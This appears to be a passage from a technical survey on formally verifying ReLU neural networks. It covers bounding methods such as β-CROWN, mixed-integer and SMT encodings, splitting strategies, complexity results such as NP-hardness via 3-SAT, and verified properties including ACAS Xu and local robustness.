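Wang and colleagues developed β-CROWN to solve this problem. It subtracts each condition from the output formula after multiplying it by a number β that is at least 0:

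y ≥ 2·x1 − β1(x1 + x2) − β2(x1 − x2).

This inequality holds for every input in the case because the subtracted terms are never negative there. With both multipliers at 0, it gives the old bound of −2. With both at 0.5, the bound is −1, and with both at 1, everything cancels and the bound is 0, which is the true minimum. β-CROWN searches for good multipliers the way α-CROWN searches for good slopes, and any non-negative multipliers give a sound bound.

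The multipliers can also show that a case contains no inputs. Suppose x1 is between 0.5 and 1, and the verifier considers the case where both neurons are off. Each neuron can be off on its own, but the two conditions together require x1 ≤ 0, which is outside this range. If both multipliers equal β, the lower bound on y in this case is 2β·x1, which is at least β. This bound grows without limit as β increases, which can happen only if the case is empty.

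Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with earlier methods on 100 robustness properties of a small image classifier. Each method had an hour per property.

| Bounding method | Rule for choosing splits | Average time | Average number of branches | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| β-CROWN | BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN | FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

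BaBSR uses a quick formula to estimate how much each neuron split would improve the bound. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) computes bounds for the top few candidates from that estimate and picks the best. With the same rule, β-CROWN examined about 500 times as many branches as the linear programming method and still finished in a tenth of the time. The times are only roughly comparable, because Wang and colleagues took the linear programming result from the original report. A method that used CROWN without the case conditions averaged 695 seconds and timed out on 17% of the properties.

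Splitting can also prove robustness for more inputs than a tighter relaxation can. On one handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist attacks, CROWN alone proved robustness for 1% of 200 test images. A tighter semidefinite relaxation proved it for 43.4% but took over 20 hours per image. β-CROWN with branch and bound proved it for 70.5%, taking an average of 21 seconds per image. No method could have proved it for more than 76.5%, because an attack succeeded on the other images.

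### Mixed-integer programming

Instead of running its own branch and bound, a verifier can write the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU needs one variable δ that is either 0 or 1. The encoding that Bunel and colleagues use for h = ReLU(z), with l ≤ z ≤ u, is:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·δ
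- h ≤ z − l(1 − δ)
- δ is 0 or 1.

If δ = 0, the third line becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and the second line then requires z ≤ 0. If δ = 1, the fourth line becomes h ≤ z, so h = z, and the first line requires z ≥ 0. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly. To verify the small network, a general-purpose solver maximizes h1 + h2 under two copies of these constraints and finds a maximum of 2.

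These solvers also use branch and bound. They first let δ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. The third and fourth lines then allow the largest h when u·δ = z − l(1 − δ). This gives δ = (z − l)/(u − l), so h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). This is the same upper line as before, so the solvers start from the triangle relaxation. They then set individual δ variables to 0 or 1, which amounts to splitting on neurons.

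The solver's speed depends on how tight l and u are. The encoding remains exact if l = −10 and u = 10 for both neurons in the small network, but the starting bound on y rises from 3 to 11. For some small classifiers, Wang and colleagues spent 80% of the time budget on mixed-integer programs that tightened the ranges of hidden neurons before starting branch and bound.

### SMT search and clause learning

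A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true at once. For the small network, the constraints are the input ranges, the two weighted sums, the negated property y > 2.5 and a choice for each ReLU: either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0.

Trying every combination of choices would be slow in a larger network. Reluplex, an early solver for neural networks, delays these choices. It begins with values that satisfy the linear constraints but may break some ReLUs, such as x1 = x2 = 0 with h1 = 2 and h2 = 1. Both hidden values should be 0 at this input, so Reluplex adjusts the values to repair the ReLUs. It splits into cases only when repairs keep failing. Its successor, Marabou, also combines this kind of constraint solving with case splits.

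SMT solvers can also learn from failed cases. For example, when x1 ≥ 0.5, h1 and h2 cannot both be off. After finding this conflict, a solver can record a rule, called a clause, that "h1 is on or h2 is on". In a network with hundreds of other neurons, the same impossible combination could appear in many branches, and the clause rules out all of them. The clause also saves splits, because if the solver later sets h1 to off, it can immediately set h2 to on.

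NeuralSAT combines this kind of clause learning with bounds on the neurons. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it runs on many different benchmarks without parameter tuning, which is unusual among competition tools. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse learned conflicts across related verification queries in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*. Reuse is safe when, for instance, a later query covers a smaller box with the same network and output condition, because removing inputs cannot make an impossible combination possible.

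### Which methods always reach an answer

Splitting on neurons must end for a ReLU network because it has finitely many neurons. Once every unstable neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is linear in that case, and the verifier can find the exact bound if it uses the conditions that define the case. Ordinary CROWN doesn't use these conditions, so combining it with neuron splits is not complete unless another solver checks for cases that no input satisfies, as Wang and colleagues point out.

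*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) extends the completeness result to other piecewise linear activations, such as leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. The result does not hold for tanh and sigmoid, which are smooth S-shaped functions. Each piece of a split curve is still curved, so some approximation error remains after any finite number of splits. Splitting still tightens the bounds, and α,β-CROWN uses it for networks with smooth activations.

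Input splits work with any activation, but they may never finish if the property holds with no margin, as with y ≤ 2 in the small network. However often the verifier cuts the square parallel to its sides, one box still has (1, 1) as a corner. In that box x1 − x2 can be positive or negative, so h2 is unstable. If the box is a small square with side a, the linear bound is 2 + a/2, which is always greater than 2. But to prove y ≤ 2.001, this box only has to shrink to a side of 0.002.

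| Method | Best upper bound on y in the small network | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic, no splits | 4 | No |
| Linear bounds or zonotopes, no splits | 3 | No |
| Exact star sets | 2 | Yes, for piecewise linear networks |
| Mixed-integer programming | 2 | Yes, for piecewise linear networks |
| SMT search | 2 | Yes, for piecewise linear networks |
| Branch and bound on neurons, with case conditions | 2 | Yes, for piecewise linear networks |
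| Branch and bound on inputs, with linear bounds | Any number above 2 | Only if the property holds or fails by some margin |

### Splitting inputs or neurons

A complete verifier eventually returns an answer, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of splits. The better choice in practice depends mainly on how many inputs vary.

The 2017 paper *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* argued for input splitting. Each case remains a box, so the verifier can recompute all the bounds without handling extra conditions. When a network has few inputs and the region is wide, halving the range of one input narrows the ranges of many neurons at once. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, whose method is described below, used input splits for the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs and 300 hidden neurons.

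Input splitting is less practical for images because they have many more inputs. Halving each of five inputs once gives 32 boxes, but halving each of the 3,072 values in a small colour photograph gives 2^3072. Halving only a few of them hardly changes the range of a neuron that adds up many pixels. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) calls input splitting inefficient in this setting and splits only on ReLUs. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) also describes ReLU splits as more effective for large networks.

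Current tools partly follow the same rule. PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. CORA splits both at the same time.

### Looking ahead before splitting

A poor choice of which neuron to split on near the start of branch and bound adds a lot of computation, because the verifier may have to repeat the same work in every branch below it. The method in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) spends extra time on the early choices. It selects some promising neurons, temporarily splits on each one, then splits again inside the resulting cases and measures the progress. FSB tests only one level of splits.

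Marabou measures progress by counting the neurons that stop being unstable. If a split settles *a* neurons in one case and *b* in the other, its score is *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). A split that settles five neurons in each case scores about 2.3, while one that settles nine and one scores about 0.8. The formula favours balanced splits because the verifier has to finish both cases. Trial splits can also produce permanent facts, since a neuron that is on in both cases must be on throughout the original problem.

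Davis and colleagues report "up to 57% more solved instances" with lookahead. The 57% comes from one Marabou benchmark, where adding lookahead to the BaBSR splitting rule raised the number of solved problems from 30 to 47 out of 235. Across all the Marabou benchmarks, lookahead with the same rule raised the total from 1,192 to 1,228 out of 2,355, an increase of 3%. With Marabou's other splitting rule, the total rose by 2%.

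The largest gain also depends heavily on one setting, which the main experiments fix at five. With a value of four or six, Marabou solved 36 problems on that benchmark instead of 47, still a 20% gain over no lookahead.

In α,β-CROWN, which already used FSB, lookahead increased the number of problems solved from 617 to 619 out of 1,072. It had a clearer effect on speed, with an average speedup of 15% to 24%, depending on the network, on problems that needed branch and bound for a proof. Lookahead is most useful for hard problems. It shortened one Marabou run from 538 to 66 seconds, but lengthened an easy one from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds because the trial splits took longer than the original proof.

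### Removing the part already proven

Branch and bound usually discards a bound that fails to prove the property on the whole region. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) observed in *Clip-and-Verify* that such a bound often proves the property on part of the region. In the small network, the first linear bound, y ≤ x1 + 2, already proves y ≤ 2.5 wherever x1 ≤ 0.5. The verifier can remove that part and continue with x1 between 0.5 and 1, where the next bound is 2.4. The proof takes two bounds instead of the five in the earlier run.

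The unproven part of a box usually has a slanted edge, which Clip-and-Verify handles in two ways. Relaxed clipping replaces the unproven part with the smallest box that contains it, which is quick but can put back some of what was removed. For example, if the unproven part is the half of the square where x1 + x2 ≥ 0, the smallest box around it is the whole square. Complete clipping keeps the slanted edge as a condition when it recomputes the bounds of individual neurons. For a neuron with input 2·x1 + x2, relaxed clipping leaves the minimum at −3, while complete clipping raises it to −1.

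Both methods also work with neuron splits, because fixing a neuron as on or off limits the possible inputs. They tighten the ranges of hidden neurons, which most verifiers compute only once, at the start, to save time. In an example by Zhou and colleagues, recomputing these ranges from scratch could take 10 seconds per case, compared with 0.3 seconds for updating them after relaxed clipping. Complete clipping uses a specialized GPU procedure that was more than 880 times faster than a standard linear programming solver at similar accuracy.

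These results are for input splitting on three competition benchmarks. "Relaxed" includes a change that splits each box before clipping it, and all times are for the properties the tool proved.

| Benchmark | Cases without clipping | Cases, relaxed | Cases, complete | Time, relaxed | Time, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (controller stability) | 142.3 million | 66.4 million | 5.3 million | 98 s | 84 s |
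| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million | 150 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys (computer systems) | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

The paper's headline 96% reduction is for complete clipping on lsnc. The time saved is much smaller, since the tool took 115 seconds on that benchmark without clipping. On nn4sys, complete clipping produced the fewest cases but took more than twice as long as relaxed clipping, because it does more work per case. Clipping proved only one additional property across the three benchmarks.

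Clipping made more difference on harder problems. It made proofs possible on three control tasks that cover wide ranges of physical states, where the tool had failed to finish within three days without it. When β-CROWN split neurons in image classifiers, adding clipping raised the number of properties it proved from 119 to 126 on one benchmark and from 135 to 140 on another. The gains were similar when the verifier also used cutting planes, which are extra constraints that link several neurons.

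### Cutting the input region at an angle

Input splitting failed to prove y ≤ 2 because every cut was parallel to a side of the square. A diagonal cut along x1 = x2 separates the inputs where h2 is on from those where it is off. Splitting on a neuron in the first hidden layer makes this kind of cut.

*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) uses this idea to improve verifiers that split inputs. It gives the example of a two-neuron network that returns the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1. The output is never greater than 1, but linear bounds give an upper limit of 1.5. A single diagonal cut lowers that limit to 1, which no finite number of ordinary input splits can do.

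Most input-splitting tools can only process boxes, so Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, switches to coordinates in which the diagonal is parallel to an axis. It adds a linear layer at the front of the network to convert back to the original coordinates, and uses a small linear program to find the new input ranges. The box in the new coordinates can include points outside the original region, so DCut also analyses the network in the original coordinates, keeping the information it has found about which neurons are on or off.

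Neurons in later layers don't have an exact linear formula in the inputs, only linear lower and upper bounds. DCut makes up to three cases for such a neuron. The neuron is on where the lower bound is at least 0, off where the upper bound is at most 0, and uncertain elsewhere. The uncertain case may need further cuts, and Hjort and Rezine do not guarantee that the process ends.

Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with the verifier ReluVal on the ACAS Xu networks. DCut needed fewer cases in 93.5% of the problems. One proof took DCut 64 cases and ReluVal 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.6% of the problems, because it has to solve linear programs to make each cut. ReluVal dates from 2018, and Hjort and Rezine did not test DCut against α,β-CROWN or Marabou. The experiment shows that angled cuts can greatly reduce the number of cases, but it gives no reason yet to expect faster proofs than those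 of current verifiers.

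## Why the cost grows with the domain and the network

In branch and bound, the number of cases can double with every split. The computation a proof requires depends on the width of the input region, the number of inputs that vary, the number of unstable neurons and the number of layers. The number of unstable neurons has the most direct effect, because the verifier splits on them. Wider regions, more varying inputs and more layers tend to make more neurons unstable and to loosen the bounds.

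### How the cases multiply

An unstable neuron can be on or off, so k unstable neurons allow up to 2^k sign cases. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, β-CROWN reached roughly 1,800 cases per second. At that rate, 2^20 cases take ten minutes and 2^50 take about 20,000 years.

A verifier rarely checks every case separately, because one tight bound can settle many at once. A bound is less likely to do this on a wider region. An example is the earlier small network, with h1 = max(0, x1 + x2), h2 = max(0, x1 − x2) and y = h1 + h2, on a box centred at (0.5, 0.1) in which each input may change by up to ε.

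| ε | Unstable neurons | Sign cases, at most | Linear upper bound on y | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 1.55 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2.3 | 2 |

In the smallest box both sums stay positive, so the network is linear there and the bound is exact. As the box grows, first h2 and then h1 becomes unstable, and the error at each unstable neuron grows. If a neuron's input ranges from −w to w, the upper line is w/2 above the ReLU at zero, so doubling the range doubles the gap. The verifier therefore has more cases to consider and a weaker bound for ruling them out.

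Adding inputs has a similar effect. If each input can change by up to ε, a neuron's weighted sum can change by up to ε times the sum of its weights' absolute values. Suppose every weight is 0.01 and ε is 1/255. If one input varies, the weighted sum changes by at most 0.00004. If all 3,072 values of a small colour photograph vary, it can change by 0.12, which is enough to make many more neurons unstable.

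Depth adds to the error because each layer's bounds start from those of the layer before, as König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, explain. It can also multiply the number of linear pieces. The tent map shows both effects with a single input x between 0 and 1:

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5).

Suppose a small ReLU network computes a tent function, which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Feeding its output into a second copy of the network gives two peaks and four linear pieces, and chaining L copies gives 2^L pieces. Each copy has only one unstable neuron, so 20 copies have 20 unstable neurons and 2^20 = 1,048,576 pieces. Every combination of signs for the inputs to those 20 neurons occurs for some x between 0 and 1.

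The output never leaves the range from 0 to 1, but interval arithmetic doubles its upper limit at every copy and reaches 1,024 after ten. Linear bounds avoid this growth. With a slope of 1/2 for the lower line, they give t(x) ≤ 2x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1, and the upper line gives t(x) ≥ 0. The input to the next copy is therefore also between 0 and 1, so the verifier can prove 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 at any depth without splitting. The number of pieces limits how many cases a proof might need, but a proof may need far fewer.

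### A logic problem written as a network

Some properties, however, seem to require a search through the cases. The standard way to show this is to express a known hard problem as a verification problem.

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Each clause has three alternatives, like "a or b or not c". Checking a proposed choice of values is quick, but there are 2^v choices for v variables, and no known method always finds one that works, whenever one exists, in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the formula's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. 3-SAT is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and also in NP itself.

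Each variable in the formula becomes a network input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Each clause becomes a neuron that computes ReLU(1 − the sum of the clause's three alternatives), where "not c" counts as 1 − c. For "a or b or not c", this is ReLU(c − a − b). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, the neuron outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true.

Fractions would defeat this test, because setting every input to 0.5 makes all the clause neurons zero. So each input x also gets a penalty,

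ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1),

which equals x or 1 − x, whichever is smaller, and is zero only at 0 and 1. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) uses nearly the same formula to push inputs towards 0 or 1 in its own hardness proofs.

The output y is the sum of all the clause neurons and penalties. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons and one output. For example, 100 variables and 400 clauses need 600 hidden neurons.

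If some choice of values satisfies the formula, y is 0 at that input. If none does, y is at least 1 on the whole domain. In that case, rounding each value of any input to the nearer of 0 and 1 makes some clause false. Before rounding, each of that clause's three alternatives therefore had a value equal to its variable's penalty, so the clause neuron is at least 1 minus those three penalties. Since y also includes the penalties, it is at least 1.

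The property "y ≥ 0.5 for every input" is therefore true exactly when the formula has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also be a fast 3-SAT solver. Katz and colleagues published the first proof that ReLU verification is NP-hard in 2017. The 2025 competition included a benchmark called sat-relu.

The search for a counterexample is also in NP. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) describes a standard certificate, which is a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. With these fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program finds a matching counterexample in polynomial time if there is one. The counterexample itself may not work as a certificate because writing down a real number can take too many digits.

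Verification can still be hard in the worst case on a smaller region, since larger weights can stretch a tiny box to the size of the original one. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is hard even with one hidden layer and one output, on any fixed domain that contains an open set, such as a ball of any size. The problem also stays hard when inputs are restricted to 0 and 1, because the variables in 3-SAT already take only those values.

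### One input is enough

The 3-SAT network needs an input for every variable, but networks with few inputs can also be hard to verify. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that finding a counterexample is NP-complete even for a network with one input, one output and at most four neurons in each layer, if the number of layers can grow.

The proof stores the values of all the variables in the digits of one number x between 0 and 1. In base 4, the digit 1 stands for true and 3 for false, so "true, false, true" becomes 0.131, which is 29/64. Binary digits would not work, because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and a ReLU network's output cannot jump. With digits 1 and 3, codes that start with 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and codes that start with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1, so a continuous function can output the correct digit on each range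 and change gradually in the gap. Subtracting that digit from 4x brings the next one to the front. A few neurons can go through the digits one at a time and test them against each clause, using more layers instead of more inputs.

Most values of x are not valid codes, so the network also needs a penalty for the rest of the interval. Bournez and colleagues start with this function:

- F(x) = 4x − 1 if x is at least 1/4 and less than 1/2
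- F(x) = 4x − 3 if x is at least 3/4
- F(x) = 1 otherwise.

Each application of F removes a valid first digit and sends anything else to 1, where it stays. After n applications, the result is zero at exactly 2^n points, one for each assignment of true or false to n variables. For n = 2, the points are 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16. F has jumps at 1/4 and 3/4, which the network replaces with very steep slopes. These slopes create some false zeros, which a later stage corrects. The finished network's output reaches 0 if the formula has a solution and is at least 1/2 everywhere if it doesn't.

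Bassan and colleagues had claimed hardness for one input a year earlier, but their argument has a gap. It maps an interval exactly onto a set of separate 0/1 vectors. No continuous function can do this, which is why the newer proof needs its penalty.

The result depends heavily on exact arithmetic. For m clauses and n variables, the steep slopes have a width of about 4^−(m² + m + 2mn + 2n + 2). With 40 clauses and 10 variables, that is about 10^−1482, far below the smallest positive number that standard 64-bit arithmetic can represent. In fixed precision, verifying a one-input network is manageable as long as each run is fast. A single 32-bit input has at most 2^32 possible values, which would take about 72 minutes to enumerate at a million per second. Fixed precision does not remove the difficulty for the earlier 3-SAT network, because its weights are no larger than 2, its solutions are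 at inputs of 0 and 1, and its output either reaches 0 at a solution or is at least 1 everywhere.

Verification can be even harder when a network is applied repeatedly, as when engineers check a controller over many time steps to see whether its state can ever enter a forbidden region. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that a ReLU network with four neurons per layer can simulate any computer program when its output becomes its next input.

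The problem is NP-complete when the number of steps is limited to T and T itself counts toward the problem's size. If T is written in binary, a short query can specify an enormous number of steps, and the problem becomes NEXP-complete, so it cannot be solved in polynomial time even if P = NP. With no limit on the steps, the problem is undecidable, so no program can answer it correctly for every network.

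The same paper covers smooth activations such as tanh, using a relaxed version of the problem. The verifier only has to distinguish networks whose output comes within δ of the forbidden region from those whose output always stays more than 2δ away. This version is NP-complete with six neurons per layer.

The paper concludes from its results for repeated networks that verification gets harder with depth or the number of steps "and not along width". That is too strong as a general rule, because the 3-SAT network above has only one hidden layer and becomes hard to verify as it gets wider. The results do show that a narrow network can still be hard to verify.

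### Limits that make verification tractable

Fixing the number of unstable neurons helps because k unstable neurons require solving at most 2^k linear programs, however many stable neurons the network has. If no neuron is unstable, one linear program is enough. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) makes the same point about networks without ReLUs.

If the number of inputs and the number of layers are both fixed, the number of regions is also limited by a polynomial in the number of neurons per layer. With two inputs, each neuron in the first hidden layer divides the plane along a line, and n lines create at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. For 300 neurons, that is 45,151 regions, compared with 2^300 combinations of signs. With d inputs, the maximum grows roughly as n^d. Each later layer can divide every region again, so the limit for L layers of n neurons grows roughly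 as n^(dL).

For a fixed number of inputs d and layers L, the number of regions grows at most polynomially with the layer width n, on the order of n^(dL), but that can still be far too many to check. Five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons give a bound of roughly 50^30, or about 10^51.

| What is fixed | What can grow | Worst case in exact arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Number of unstable neurons | Everything else | Polynomial time |
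| Number of inputs and layers | Neurons per layer | Polynomial time |
| One neuron per layer | Layers | Polynomial time |
| One hidden layer, one output | Inputs and neurons | NP-hard |
| One input, one output, four neurons per layer | Layers | NP-complete |
| Four neurons per layer, reused without a time limit | Number of passes | Undecidable |

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* also gives the result for one neuron per layer. Each layer of such a network passes only one number to the next, so with one input the output never switches between rising and falling, and the network has few linear pieces. For networks with one real input, the cases of two and three neurons per layer remain open.

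Many inputs are less of a problem if they don't interact. In an additive network, the output is a sum of functions that each depend on one input. The network's smallest output over a box is the sum of each function's smallest value, so each function can be checked separately. With 50 inputs of 256 levels each, this takes 12,800 runs of the individual functions instead of 256^50 runs of the whole network. Bassan and colleagues use this to give polynomial-time algorithms when each input has a short list of possible values. On continuous inputs, the individual functions can still be hard to check, since each may be a deep one-input network.

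Verification becomes hard again if even a few inputs can interact, because the 3-SAT network is a sum of functions of at most three inputs each. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) found a similar jump in difficulty for the related task of finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a network's decision when the other inputs are free to vary. For additive networks, the number of verification queries grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Once small groups of inputs can interact, the worst case requires exponentially many queries, under standard assumptions.

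### From "NP-hard" to "infeasible"

People sometimes cite NP-hardness as a reason to think that verification can never work on useful networks. Written out, the argument is:

1. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard.
2. No NP-hard problem has an algorithm that solves every case in polynomial time.
3. The networks that people want to verify are among the hard cases.
4. A problem without a polynomial-time algorithm takes too long on such cases at the sizes that matter.
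5. Therefore verifying useful networks is infeasible.

The first statement is a theorem. The second, P ≠ NP, is unproved, though most computer scientists believe it. The third is the weakest part of the argument, because the networks in the proofs have weights chosen by hand to encode a formula or a computer program. Training sets weights for a different purpose, and the theorems don't show that trained networks are equally hard to verify.

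The fourth statement also needs numbers, because NP-hardness describes how the worst case grows as problems get larger, and an exponential running time can be manageable at a particular size. In the estimate above, checking every case for twenty unstable neurons took ten minutes. A polynomial bound may also be too large to help in practice, as the limit of 50^30 regions shows.

The competition results support this reply. The winning verifier in 2026 correctly settled about 94% of the main-track problems within a time limit. Refaeli and colleagues also describe verification as NP-hard in general, but they rely on modern verifiers for their own experiments.

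But the competition's networks are not a random sample of useful networks. Kaulen and colleagues report that under the 2025 rules, the time limits for all the problems in a benchmark could total at most six hours, or an average of 3.6 minutes each for 100 problems. A network whose proofs take a week would not have had enough time. The results show that verification is sometimes feasible, but not how many deployed networks could feasibly be verified.

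Nobody has proved that trained networks are easy to verify. If P ≠ NP, no verifier can be guaranteed to finish quickly on every network. An engineer has to run the verifier on a particular network to find out how long it takes, or design the network to be easier to check.

### The same function can be harder to verify

The computation needed to verify a network depends on how the network computes its function as well as on the function itself. The lecture notes use the identity z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) to replace a linear neuron with two ReLUs. Applying the same replacement to the small network makes it harder to verify without changing its function.

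Let p = ReLU(x2) and q = ReLU(−x2), so that p − q = x2, and rewrite the second neuron as

h2 = max(0, x1 − p + q).

The output y is unchanged for every input, so its true maximum is still 2. But on the full square from −1 to 1, the network has four unstable neurons instead of two. The original linear bound was 3 because the x2 terms cancelled. After the rewrite, a verifier that bounds p and q separately can cancel them only partly, and its best linear bound rises to 3.25. The number of sign cases that contain more than a boundary line or point also rises, from four to six.

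The 2025 competition included a benchmark called relusplitter, named after a tool designed to make a network harder to verify without changing its function. Such a tool can turn a trained network into a hard case, which complicates the argument that hard cases look nothing like trained networks. It doesn't follow that ordinary training creates hard cases, and rewriting can also make a network easier to verify by removing unstable neurons.

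### Hard for one verifier, easy for another

The difficulty of a problem also depends on the verifier. König and colleagues tested several complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers, 41 trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and 38 on small colour photographs (CIFAR). They checked several robustness properties of each network, using about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time. They aimed to run the tools as an ordinary user would, without the benchmark-specific tuning available to competition teams.

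No verifier was best across all the problems. The strongest ones often solved different problems, so adding a second verifier could increase the total number solved even if it solved fewer on its own. König and colleagues measured this with the Shapley value, which averages how much a verifier adds to every possible combination of the others. They found the same pattern in results from the 2022 competition. On fully connected networks, the verifiers nnenum and PeregriNN both performed well, but each solved many problems that the other could not.

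The computation needed depends on the verifier as well as the problem, so one verifier may solve a problem that another cannot. A timeout from one tool is therefore weak evidence that a property is too hard to verify. The study covers only image classifiers and small changes to pixels, and its tools predate several of the improvements described earlier, so its rankings may no longer hold.

Running several verifiers at once and stopping when any of them returns an answer takes no longer than the fastest tool on each problem, but uses more hardware. Hardware costs are hard to compare across tools because a CPU verifier can work on a separate problem on each core, while a GPU verifier normally uses the whole card for one. A GPU tool may therefore cost more per proof even if it finishes each one sooner.

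## Which properties have been verified in practice

Researchers have checked properties of networks that classify images, advise pilots, manage databases and steer simulated vehicles. Some properties concern a single output, some compare two outputs, and others concern the behaviour over time of a machine that the network controls. Two yearly competitions publish large sets of results. VNN-COMP covers networks on their own (open-loop verification), and one category of ARCH-COMP covers networks together with the machines they control (closed-loop verification).

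### Properties of a single output

Local robustness requires a classifier to give the correct class everywhere in a small box around one input. A VNN-COMP benchmark described by Kaulen and colleagues tests this property on three networks that classify photographs of German traffic signs. Nearly every weight in these networks is either −1 or 1, a design intended for cars and other devices with limited computing power. Three images per network and five box sizes ε give 45 problems. The verifier α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 43 of them and proved robustness for none.

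An input-output rule states what the network must do in a whole class of situations:

for all x in D, f(x) lies in S,

where S is the set of acceptable outputs. The benchmark on the remaining life of aircraft components has several rules of this kind. If the sensor readings lie in certain ranges, the predicted life must lie in an expected range.

Bounded prediction error requires the network to stay close to a reference function g:

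for all x in D, |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ e.

The nn4sys benchmark includes networks that act as a database index, predicting where a record is stored from its key. The property to verify is that every key in a given interval produces a position in a specified range. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in nn4sys. However, the original index was a tree of small networks in which the first network's output determined which network ran next. Because this switching was hard to verify, the benchmark's proposers trained one larger network to replace the tree, and the proofs apply only to that replacement.

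In the aircraft-taxiing benchmark LinearizeNN, each property bounds the error of a linear formula that approximates the controller network in one part of its input space. If the bound holds, engineers can analyse the formula instead of the network, as long as they allow for the error. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 59 of the 60 bounds and refuted the other.

Some properties are too complicated to write directly in the query language, VNN-LIB. In one benchmark, a network predicts generator settings for electrical grids, and the property limits how far those settings may violate physical constraints such as the maximum power on a line. Calculating the violation requires sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB did not support, so the proposers added the calculation to the end of the network. The property then became a simple limit on the output.

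### ACAS Xu

The best-known input-output rules are for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Jia and Rinard trained their own networks for it, but VNN-COMP uses the original 45 networks. Each has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. The five inputs describe the aircraft's relative position, heading and speeds. The five outputs are scores for the possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

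The previous advisory and the vertical separation are not inputs. They determine which of the 45 networks runs. For example, property 6 applies to the network for two aircraft with no vertical separation and a previous advisory of "clear of conflict". MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a software tutorial, explains that this network must continue to advise "clear of conflict" if the aircraft are more than 12,000 feet apart. As a formula, the property is

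for all x in D, y_clear < y_i for each of the other four advisories i.

MathWorks multiplies the outputs by −1 so that the highest score marks the chosen output, as in most classifiers. Running the original query on the modified network without also reversing the inequality would check the opposite of the intended rule.

The benchmark checks the first four of its ten properties on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, for a total of 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 problems. The first verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds per problem so that the whole set would fit within six hours. Three tools (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum) solved all 186 within the limit. Faster hardware may explain part of the improvement, since the early runs used different machines.

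All three tools proved 139 of the ACAS Xu properties and refuted 47. The verifiers therefore succeeded on this benchmark, but the networks violate about a quarter of the properties. A counterexample to one of these properties shows that the network gives the wrong advisory in some state. The aircraft would not necessarily collide, because the network issues new advisories as the encounter continues.

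### Properties that compare two outputs

Monotonicity requires that raising one input never lowers the output:

for all x and x' in D that differ only in input j, if x_j ≤ x'_j then f(x) ≤ f(x').

The small network from earlier, y = max(0, x1 + x2) + max(0, x1 − x2), is monotonic in x1 because each of its four formulas stays constant or rises as x1 rises. It is not monotonic in x2, because when x1 = 0, the output falls from 1 to 0 as x2 rises from −1 to 0.

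In the aircraft-component benchmark, monotonicity properties are local, like robustness, because they cover shifts of 5% to 20% from a single set of readings. The nn4sys benchmark also has monotonicity properties for networks that estimate how many records a database query will return. A verifier can check a pair of inputs by running two copies of the network side by side as one larger network, but this can double the number of inputs that vary.

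Individual fairness also compares pairs of inputs. It requires two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, to receive the same decision:

for all x and x' in D that differ only in the protected attribute, decision(f(x)) = decision(f(x')).

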